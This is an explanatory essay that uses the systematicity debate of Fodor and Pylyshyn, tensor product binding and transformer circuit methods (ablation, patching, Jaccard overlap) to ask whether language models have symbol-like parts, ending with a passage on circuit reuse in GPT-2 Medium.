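# Shared circuits across tasks as a test of symbol-like structure in language models

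## The systematicity argument and the parts of a language model

The systematicity argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that minds build thoughts out of reusable parts, much as speakers build sentences out of words. Its premise is that anyone who understands the sentence "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used it against neural networks. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the fact that a system is a neural network does not by itself give a reason to expect such parts.

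Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also neural networks, though far larger than any that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Researchers can inspect such a model completely, unlike a brain. They can record every number inside it while it runs, change any of them, and see what happens to the answer. They can also compare what happens inside it on two different tasks. Experiments can therefore provide at least some evidence on a question that philosophers mostly argued about without them. Understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of the argument and of the parts of a model.

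### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing against connectionism, a movement in psychology that modelled the mind as a network of many simple units. In a typical connectionist model, each connection multiplies the activity it carries by an adjustable weight, and each unit adds up the activity that reaches it and changes its state accordingly. The network learns by changing its weights. The opposing view, which they called classical, holds that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, as in an ordinary computer. Both sides accepted that mental states stand for things in the world, but they disagreed over whether those states have parts that also stand for things.

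Their simplest illustration is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A classical machine writes the expression "A&B" on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears, it writes "P". The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a physical piece, and the rule works by picking that piece out. In the network version, one node is labeled "A&B", another is labeled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The network reaches the same answer, but its first node has no meaningful parts. Only the node's label contains an "A", and erasing the labels would not change what the network does.

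The argument begins with the claim that abilities are systematic. The ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected to the ability to produce/understand certain others". A tourist with a phrase book can memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is a separate item. Native speakers are never in that position. (The claim concerns how words combine. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since someone can know "cat" and never have met "deciduous conifer".) Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim from language to thought, and from people to animals. An animal without systematic thought could represent one thing as bearing a relation to another but not the reverse. A trainer could teach it to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never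 the one in which the triangle is larger. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that whether animal thought is systematic is an empirical question, but bet that such animals are not the norm.

Linguists already had a better-known argument for the same conclusion, based on productivity, the capacity for endlessly many thoughts or sentences. For example, "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" can be extended indefinitely. According to the argument, a finite brain can manage this only by building long thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted this argument but set it aside because its premise was open to dispute. Nobody has ever understood infinitely many sentences, so the premise is that people have an unlimited competence they can't fully show because their memory, attention and lifespan are limited. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected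 this premise, pointing to how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The systematicity argument relies only on short sentences that people actually understand, and so "you get, in effect, the same conclusion, but from a weaker premise". It also suits experiments on language models, since researchers can test pairs of short sentences but not infinitely many long ones.

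The pattern would make sense if sentences were built from shared parts. Suppose English has a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. With "John", "the girl" and "loves", the rule yields four sentences, including "John loves John", so a speaker who knows the rule and the three pieces can form all four. If sentences had no parts, "John loves the girl" would be no more related to "the girl loves John" than "rabbit" is to "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts and conclude that the mental states behind the two sentences "must be made of the same parts".

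Besides being shared, each part must make roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs, a condition they call compositionality. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing "kick" and "bucket" is little help with "kick the bucket". Inference also depends on compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. A part that occurred in two tasks but did unrelated work in each would fail the condition.

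The argument continues that a designer can build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" and also from "P and Q", but can just as easily build one that draws only the first inference, or one that simplifies only the premises it acquired on a particular day. Since every node is a separate item, having one node implies nothing about having another. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare such a mind to a list, which can contain any collection of items. They call minds with such isolated abilities "punctate", and hold that there are none. A connectionist could adopt a policy of never building a node for "John loves the girl" without one for "the girl loves John", but this would only stipulate the pattern. Something in nature would still have to produce it, and the only mechanism they knew of that could was a system of symbols with parts.

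One of their footnotes discusses a subtler design, proposed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in which one unit stands for John as the one who loves and a different unit stands for John as the one who is loved. The first unit would be active for both "John loves the girl" and "John loves Mary", so it is a reusable part of a sort. But it has no relation to the second unit, so the design doesn't explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Reuse alone would therefore not satisfy them, because they require the same part to stand for John in every role.

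*Systematicity redux*, by McLaughlin, states the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If a network theory cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols, it offers no alternative to the classical theory. To implement a system is to be the machinery it runs on. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the VAX, a computer of the day. An engineer can truthfully describe a VAX as a network in which excitation spreads between threshold elements, but it is still a symbol processor at the level of its programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to the idea that the brain is a network in this sense, but they denied that the network would then be the theory of how people think.

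This makes the argument hard to refute by building a network that behaves systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that nobody in the original debate doubted that a network could do so. They imagine a language of exactly four sentences, which a logician would write aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table listing all four would give a speaker everything they need, and is probably the most efficient way to store the language. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences and never just three, the table wouldn't explain why. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that a single network with compositional abilities would leave the argument standing, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict its main point.

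The classical explanation also has a weakness, because a symbol system can have gaps if it includes a rule that keeps "John" out of the object position. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a rule makes the system more complicated and needs a special justification, so symbols give systematicity by default. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who concludes that compositional symbols do not entail systematicity.

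### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why one might want to examine a speaker's internal states. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how to combine them. Another has learned a hundred facts, one for each sentence. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart by testing them on those hundred sentences. Evans suggested introducing an eleventh name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it with the other nine predicates. In principle, one could also examine the speaker's internal states directly, but with people that is rarely practical.

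With large language models, the difficulties are reversed. Researchers can examine the internal states, but Evans's test depends on knowing what the speaker has met before. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that outside researchers do not know what a large pre-trained model saw in training. A model that handles "the fish ate the octopus" may have combined familiar words in a new way, or it may have already seen a very similar sentence.

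Vegner and colleagues also recall a warning from animal psychology. Experimenters showed animals a pair of items that were either alike or different, then asked them to choose another pair with the same relation. Success seemed to show that the animals grasped "same" and "different". Researchers later found that some animals solved the task by responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without reasoning about relations. Language models might likewise pass a test of systematicity in a way its designer did not foresee. The 1988 claim was primarily about representations, with behaviour as the evidence for them.

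Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that symbols correspond to real physical structures in the brain and that the physical structure of the symbols causes behaviour. They would not count a system as classical if it contained structured expressions but did not depend on their structure to operate. Finding structured information inside a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model is classical. Researchers can often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information off a model's internal activity, but a successful probe does not show whether the model uses that information. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer from whose activity experimenters could recover the hidden variables of a task, although the model did not use them on unfamiliar problems. To show that a part causes behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the behaviour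 changes.

### Taking a transformer apart

The networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and this list starts off what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a running total, one for each position in the text, that passes through the model from the first layer to the last. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron"). Heads and blocks alike take their input from the stream and add their output back into it. At the end, therefore, the stream at any position is a plain sum:

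final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

The model uses this sum to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

Researchers can study the parts of the model separately because they can remove one term from the sum and leave the others in. But later heads and blocks take their input from the stream, so removing an early term also changes their outputs.

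Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head determines which earlier positions to draw on and, separately, what to copy from them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". A head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the word that followed it, "Sally", into the stream at the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues, who named these induction heads, found that they develop only in models with at least two layers of attention. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the preceding token at each position.

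An MLP block transforms what is already in the stream at each position and moves nothing between positions. It does this with neurons, which are much like the units of the old connectionist models. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, depending on the result, adds more or less of a fixed pattern back in. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, and the stream may have hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The scale at which a researcher looks therefore matters a great deal, because two tasks could depend on the same MLP block without sharing any neurons. Here "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block, not an individual neuron.

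Researchers also look for features, which are directions in the model's activity that stand for something. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers, and the model can add more or less of it. In a classic example from earlier word-embedding systems, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

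Features often don't correspond to single neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that partly overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Two numbers can represent red and blue as directions at right angles, but that leaves no room for green. Three directions 120 degrees apart make room for all three colours, but some mixtures can no longer be told apart. A dark red, for example, has the same pair of numbers as a salmon pink that mixes full red with two-thirds each of green and blue. This confusion disappears if no more than two of the three colours are ever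 present together. Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in small networks with five features and two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

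Two unrelated tasks can activate the same neuron simply because training packed two unrelated features into it, which complicates counting the parts that tasks share. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing.

### Circuits and the tests for them

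A circuit is the small set of parts and connections that causes a model's behaviour on a task. For "Aunt Sally", it would include the induction head and the earlier head whose output it uses. Researchers find circuits by intervening while the model is running. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a software library originally by Neel Nanda that lets users store, remove or replace activity at any point in a run.

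Ablation means switching a part off. If the model stops predicting "Sally" after someone ablates a certain head, then the model needed that head. The simplest method is to set the head's output to zero, but the rest of the network may never receive that value in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input. Many researchers prefer to replace the output with its average over many texts, which removes the information specific to the current text.

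Patching replaces a part's activity on one input with its activity on another. For example, researchers can run the model on a text about Aunt Sally and again with "Mary" in place of "Sally", then copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the model now predicts "Mary", that head carries the name. Patching is more informative than ablation, which can show that the model needs a part without showing what the part contributes.

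Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask how much of the behaviour it accounts for. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what survives. Faithfulness is the usual name for the result, and a common way to calculate it is

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

If the logit for "Sally" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4 in the whole model, 3.6 in the circuit alone, and 0 in the fully ablated model, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. The whole model scores 1 by definition, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is small.

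Researchers usually compare the circuits for two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If circuits of 10 and 15 components share 5, they contain 20 different components in total, so the index is 5/20, or 0.25.

Whether an index of 0.25 is high depends on the sizes of the circuits. In a model with 100 components, two random circuits of 20 will have about 4 components in common, for an index near 0.11. Two random circuits of 50 will have about 25 in common, which raises the index to 0.33 even if the tasks are unrelated. Unequal sizes lower the index, so a circuit of 5 that lies entirely inside a circuit of 50 scores only 0.1. The index also doesn't measure what a shared component does in each task, so Hinton's unit for John-as-lover would count the same as a symbol for John.

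Still, ablation and patching fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim rather well. They held that the parts of thoughts are physical things that cause behaviour, and these tools test for physical causes. If a model's abilities to understand "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" depend on common parts, those parts are somewhere among its heads, blocks and neurons, and damaging them should harm both abilities.

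## What each account predicts inside the network

Shared parts alone would not show that a language model uses symbols, because a model made of narrow rules can also apply the same rule to many inputs. Interpreting an experiment therefore requires knowing what each account of the model predicts. The predictions differ most about what happens when a researcher removes a part, adds a word, or moves a part to a new place.

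### The three accounts

*Language of Thought* (Aydede, 1997) takes its two-part definition of the classical account from Fodor and Pylyshyn. First, the system has simple representations that combine into complex ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, the structure of a representation causally affects what the system does with it. For example, a rule that turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary is loved by John" has to respond to which name comes first.

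On the implementational account, a neural network can meet both conditions at a higher level of description, as a VAX computer does at the level of its programs. A single step at that level may be many scattered steps in the hardware. A language model is a neural network, so the classical account could hardly be true of it in any other way. The two accounts are therefore the same in what they imply the model can do, but they can differ in how clearly its symbols must be visible in the neurons.

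According to the bag-of-heuristics account, the model has many narrow rules, each for particular inputs, and answers by adding up their outputs, with no general procedure at any level. Researchers use the phrase for arithmetic in language models, where a neuron may respond only to answers in a certain range. Many such neurons can together favour the right answer even though none of them does addition.

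Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact, general circuits exist alongside shallow rules of thumb in the same network. Different accounts may therefore fit the same model on different tasks, so it makes more sense to ask which account fits how a model handles a particular task than which fits the model as a whole.

### A language of 450 sentences

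Take a small language with ten names and five verbs, in which every sentence has the form "John loves Mary" and the two names must differ. It has 10 × 5 × 9 = 450 sentences. Suppose a network understands all of them, meaning it can always answer who does what to whom. It could do this in at least three ways.

The network could have a list of 450 entries, one for each sentence. Or it could have a symbol scheme, with 15 entries for the words, two roles (the one who acts and the one acted upon) and a rule for combining them.

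The third way is a middle scheme with 100 pieces, each of which joins a name, a verb and a role. One piece stands for John as the one who loves, another for John as the one who is loved, and a third for John as the one who hates. To represent "John loves Mary", the network activates "John as the one who loves" and "Mary as the one who is loved". This is Hinton's design from the 1988 debate, applied to a whole language, and it is an example of a bag of heuristics. The list is the extreme case, with a separate rule for each sentence.

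In the middle scheme, each piece is used in nine sentences, and the network needs fewer than a quarter as many pieces as the list has entries. Yet "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have no piece in common. "John loves Mary" shares a piece with only 16 of the other 449 sentences: the eight others in which John loves someone and the eight others in which someone loves Mary. Under the symbol scheme, it shares at least one word with 225 of the 449, and the roles and the combining rule with all of them.

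**Ablation.** In *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, Aizawa (2020) explains the link between two thoughts as a dependence, in which a thinker would not be able to think one without being able to think the other. Someone who thinks in symbols and loses the concept of John, or of loving, can no longer think either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John".

Ablation tests this dependence directly. If an entry is deleted from the list, the network loses one sentence. In the symbol scheme, deleting "John" removes 90 sentences, with John in either role and with any verb. In the middle scheme, deleting "John as the one who loves" removes nine sentences, including "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" or "John hates Mary".

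Which sentences fail matters more than the amount of damage. Aizawa points out that abilities could in principle depend on each other without being related in meaning. For example, people might be unable to think that John loves Mary unless they could also think that the cat is on the mat. This could easily happen by accident in a language model, because superposition can pack unrelated features into one neuron, and losing that neuron would damage two unrelated abilities. If the model uses symbols, removing the symbol for John should make the sentences about John fail and leave the rest intact.

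Two things could spoil the test. First, every scheme has to recognise the word "John", so removing its embedding would wipe out all 90 sentences about John even if the network used a list. The informative parts are therefore the ones after the input. Second, the ablation could remove too much at once. If one MLP block held all 100 pieces of the middle scheme, ablating it would destroy both sentences together.

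**New words.** Suppose the network learns an eleventh name from the single sentence "Ruth loves Mary". The enlarged language has 100 sentences about Ruth. Under the symbol scheme, one new entry lets the network represent all of them. Under the middle scheme, the network gains only the piece "Ruth as the one who loves". Combining this with its existing pieces for the people who are loved gives it ten sentences, but not "Mary loves Ruth" or "Ruth hates Mary". Covering all 100 takes ten new pieces. A network with a list gains only the sentence it was trained on.

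The comparison shows how easily a test can be too weak. Vegner and colleagues use a scale of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. At its lowest level, weak systematicity, a system handles new combinations if each word has already appeared in the same position. In their example, a system learns "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and then handles "Mary loves John". The middle scheme passes this test because training has supplied both pieces it needs. It would fail a test of strong systematicity, where a word appears in a position it never occupied in training.

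**Transplanted states.** With patching, a researcher could run the network on "John loves Mary" and "Sue loves Bob", then copy the state that represents John in the first run over the state that represents Sue in the second. Both the symbol scheme and the middle scheme predict that the network will then answer that John loves Bob, so this transplant doesn't distinguish them. A harder test would copy John's state into "Sue hates Bob", or move it from the role of the one who loves to the role of the one who is loved. Under the symbol scheme, the state should still work in both cases, but under the middle scheme it should fail because it represents John specifically as the one who loves.

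### How a network could hold a symbol

Nothing so far explains how a network would keep "John" separate from the role John plays. If it simply added the numbers for John to those for Mary, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would come out the same. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, which he first described in 1987 in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* and worked out more fully in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He called the places in a structure roles and the things that occupy them fillers. Each filler is a list of numbers, and so is each role. To put a filler into a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and a separate unit holds each product. The result is a tensor product, written with the sign ⊗. Leaving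 the verb aside,

"John loves Mary" = (John ⊗ lover) + (Mary ⊗ loved)

Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (2, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and that of loved (0, 1). John ⊗ lover is a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and Mary ⊗ loved has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). Their sum, which represents "John loves Mary", has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). "Mary loves John" has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences now differ. The network recovers the lover by multiplying the numbers in each row by those of the lover role (1, 0) and adding the products. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and (1, 2) is John.

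In this version, the first column represents the lover and the second the loved, so different units represent John in the two roles. The same two numbers stand for John in both columns, and the same procedure recovers them, but a researcher who compared the units would think that the network had the middle scheme. A new name requires one new list of numbers, because the roles and the multiplication stay the same. The network therefore has the symbol scheme by the test of the eleventh name.

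The roles can also be spread over several units. If the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the loved role is (0.8, −0.6), "John loves Mary" becomes a grid with the rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2, 1). Every unit now mixes something from John with something from Mary. Because the two roles are directions at right angles, the same procedure still recovers John exactly: 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1, and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

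### Whether the parts have to be present

Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). They stipulated that one expression is a classical part of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened", where tokening an expression means producing an actual instance of it. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John". But in the grid with the rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2, 1), every number mixes something from John with something from Mary, so no unit or group of units is an instance of John alone. According to Aydede, they argue that such a network may represent a structure but does not have one. The network's operations cannot be sensitive to the structure's parts, because parts that are not there cannot cause anything.

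The objection also applies to transformers, because the residual stream is a sum. By the middle layers, whatever the model has stored about John has been added to everything else at that position. A sum alone doesn't determine which parts were added, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4.

Still, the causal half of the argument seems too strong. A later unit with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 would respond to the first of John's two numbers and ignore both of Mary's, even though neither name has its own units. Patching can test for this. If a researcher changes only John's contribution to the sum and the answer changes from John to Sue, then that contribution helped cause the answer. Whether such a contribution counts as "really present" seems to depend mostly on what "present" means.

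Aydede reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Some connectionists, such as Tim van Gelder, held that a system is classical only if its complex representations literally contain the simple ones, and concluded that Smolensky's networks offer an alternative to symbols. Aydede replies that the arguments for a language of thought require only structured representations and operations that respond to the structure, however the hardware provides them. If a tensor product network has both, it has a language of thought of a new and interesting kind. On this reading, such a network supports the implementational account, and Fodor and McLaughlin set the bar higher than their own theory needed. Aydede leaves open whether any network of the time met both conditions.

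Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes a 1990 experiment that combined five names and five verbs into 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 for its passive, without first recovering the words. After training on 75 pairs, it converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and it did equally well from passive to active.

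Chalmers concludes that a network can use structure without first extracting the parts, which would contradict Fodor and McLaughlin and would not implement a classical procedure either. He adds that a lookup table would have done no better than chance on the 50 new sentences. That rules out the list but not the middle scheme. With five names and five verbs, the middle scheme has 50 pieces, each of which occurs in five of the 125 active sentences. A random 75 sentences would include nearly all of the pieces, so a network using this scheme would probably have converted all or almost all of the new sentences too. The first network had also practised on every sentence, including those later used in the test. The experiment shows that structure can be useful without being explicit, but not that the structure was general.

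Chalmers's other argument bears more directly on what to look for in a language model. He observes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks makes no exception for networks that run a symbol system. If it worked, it would prove that those networks cannot combine meanings either, which everyone agrees is false. He traces the mistake to the assumption that a concept always occupies the same units. When a network runs a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape), a given symbol is on different squares of the tape at different times, so no unit always represents it. The implementational account therefore predicts that some fixed method will find the representation of John in any sentence about him, though it need not be in the same neurons each time.

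This means that a transplant that simply copies the numbers from one role to the other could fail even in a network with symbols, because the numbers would first need converting. But the same conversion should work for every name, so a researcher could work it out from nine names and test it on the tenth. The pieces in the middle scheme have no such regularity, so a conversion worked out from nine names should fail on the tenth.

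### Two questions instead of one

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) distinguishes two styles of computation, and this distinction separates the middle scheme from the symbol scheme. In content-specific computation, a step depends on what the representations are about, as in a habit of passing from "John loves Mary" to "John is fond of Mary". In non-content-specific computation, the step is the same whatever they are about, as when someone infers "A" from "A and B". On Shea's view, a basic deep network has a large set of dispositions to give particular outputs for particular inputs, which makes it a good model of what people do automatically. Human reasoning with concepts uses both styles, and so do some networks with an added memory for individual events.

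Whether two tasks share a part is separate from whether that part is content-specific. The parts are content-specific and not shared in the list, content-specific and heavily shared in the middle scheme, and general and shared in the symbol scheme. Parts could also be general but not shared. For example, a model could have one general procedure for English sentences and a duplicate for French ones. The two tasks would then share little, although each would run on symbols.

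The amount of overlap alone therefore cannot establish or rule out symbols. A good test has to measure sharing and also check whether the shared part works for values, roles and words other than those the researcher used to find it.

Behavioural tests can't replace either measurement. Like Evans's two speakers, the three schemes give identical answers on all 450 sentences, although only the symbol scheme has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues note that a model could also have systematic representations and still behave unsystematically, because a later, unsystematic part of the model stands between them and the answer. A model that gets "Mary loves John" wrong might therefore have all the right symbols but fail to use them correctly when producing its answer.

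### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

The predictions so far assume that any system with the symbol scheme can form all 450 sentences, but Aizawa has argued for decades that this doesn't follow. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* retells his example of a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and three verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The machine still builds its sentences from meaningful parts, each of which means the same thing wherever it occurs.

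The language of 450 sentences would have the same defect if we added a rule that the first name in a sentence must come earlier in the alphabet than the second. The network would keep its 15 words, its two roles and its combining rule, but it could form only 225 sentences, and could not form the reverse of any of them. Ablating "Mary" would still damage every sentence about her. Having symbols is therefore enough to predict the effect of ablation, but predicting that abilities come in pairs also requires assuming that the combining rule is unrestricted. In *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, Werning makes the related point that systematicity has less to do with compositionality than with categories of meaning. "John" and "Mary" can change places because the rule treats them as the same kind of word.

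Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a restriction of this kind needs a special justification. That is reasonable, but it relies on a preference for simple rules, which is not part of the definition of a symbol system and so has to come from something else.

Fodor and McLaughlin repeated the 1988 complaint about networks in their reply to Smolensky. Chalmers quotes them as saying that connectionists have to explain "how systematicity could be necessary". If researchers found every part of the symbol scheme inside a language model, Fodor and McLaughlin could accept the finding and still object that the architecture did not require it, since the same transformer with different weights might have contained a list instead.

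### Training as an explanation

Chalmers responds that the relevant question is what happens under different conditions of development, not what happens in networks with different wiring. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. Connectionists would need to identify a property that makes a network systematic, then show that development leads to it from any reasonable starting point. In 1993 they had candidates for the property but no account of the development, because psychologists knew too little about how minds develop.

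Language models develop through training, which researchers can rerun. Training could also plausibly favour general parts, because they take less room in a network that has limited capacity and must handle most of the possible sentences. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, the list would need 99.9 million entries and the middle scheme 200,000 pieces, while the symbol scheme would need 1,100 words. Beckmann and Queloz describe one case in which training seems to favour general parts. In "grokking", a network first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly begins to handle new ones, usually while its internal complexity falls.

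Aizawa would probably not accept this. He compares such additions to one in Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky, and Ptolemy could account for this only by adding that the circles carrying them keep pace with the Sun. Copernicus's system needs no such addition, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. A network theory with an extra assumption that makes networks systematic would have the same problem as Ptolemy's, and so would a classical theory with an extra assumption that its rules have no gaps. Hadley concluded that both theories explain systematicity once they have their extra assumptions. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replies that both fail, because assumptions that guarantee the result can still be arbitrary.

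Training pressure doesn't look arbitrary in this way. Developers train language models to predict text for reasons unrelated to systematicity, and researchers can study the effects of training independently. Phillips (2007), in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, also doubts that planetary astronomy sets the right standard for cognitive science. Aizawa himself mentions other kinds of scientific explanation, including explanations of processes, such as how cells make proteins. An account of how training produces shared, general parts would also explain a process.

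The reply does depend on empirical facts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that new architectures do not solve the problem by themselves, and that networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalise systematically. It argues that scale and the right kind of practice help, especially meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems to get better at learning. In the language of 450 sentences, each problem might introduce a new name in one sentence and then test the network on other sentences that use it. The middle scheme would do badly at this, because one sentence supplies only one of the ten pieces it needs.

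Griffiths and colleagues also point out that symbolic systems, such as grammar and programming languages, generate much of the data these networks train on. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that training merely copied symbols that were already in the world. That may be true, but it would explain why the model has symbols, and the architecture would matter less than the 1988 argument supposed.

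Woydt and colleagues' point about single networks also applies here. To show that training explains symbol-like parts, researchers would have to find them reliably in many networks trained from different starting points. Partial success would still matter, since Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that they did not know exactly how systematic natural languages are. Aizawa thinks the real challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is.

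### The predictions

The table applies the three accounts to the language of 450 sentences. It assumes that the combining rule has no gaps and that the researcher examines the network after the input, at a fine enough scale to tell one piece from another. The classical column requires the parts to be explicitly present, as Fodor and McLaughlin do. The last column describes only the middle scheme for a bag of heuristics, because wider or narrower rules would give different numbers.

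| Test | Classical account | Implementational account | Bag-of-heuristics account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare "John loves Mary" with "Mary loves John" | The same explicit parts occur in both | One fixed method finds the same parts in both, though the neurons may differ | No pieces in common, although each piece serves eight other sentences |
| Ablate what stands for John | All 90 sentences about John fail | All 90 fail if the researcher removes John from both roles | Removing one piece makes nine sentences fail and spares "Mary loves John" |
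| Teach the name Ruth with "Ruth loves Mary" | All 100 sentences about Ruth become available | All 100 become available | Ten become available |
| Move John to another verb or role | The move works directly | The move works, if necessary after a conversion that is the same for every name | The move fails, or needs a separate conversion for each name |

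## Counting the components that two tasks share

The most direct way to look for shared parts is to find a circuit for each of two tasks and count the components they have in common. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* for two tasks with no obvious connection and found that most of the attention heads were the same. They were responding to a common complaint about circuit research, that each circuit explained only one task. If a model used separate components for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

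### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads, 384 in total. In one task, indirect object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and should continue with "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how a smaller version of GPT-2 does this. In the other task, Colored Objects, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and is then asked what colour the pencil is.

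They found the circuits by path patching, which copies a head's activity from one input to another but lets the change reach only a chosen destination. They began with the heads that most directly affected the scores of the possible answers, then worked backwards through the model, looking at each step for the heads that affected those already found. They patched only attention heads, so MLP blocks could not count towards the overlap.

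When the model reaches the second "Robert", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. Three inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the text as a signal to ignore "Robert". Mover heads there attend to names and copy the name they attend to into the output. Because the signal steers them away from "Robert", they mostly copy "Matthew". A negative mover head attends to "Robert" and lowers that name's score, and it affects the result more than any other single head.

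Colored Objects starts in the same way, and many of the same heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before. Three content gatherer heads then bring information about the question to the end of the text. This information directs the mover heads towards certain words, rather than away from them as the inhibition heads do. The mover heads are largely the same in both tasks. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

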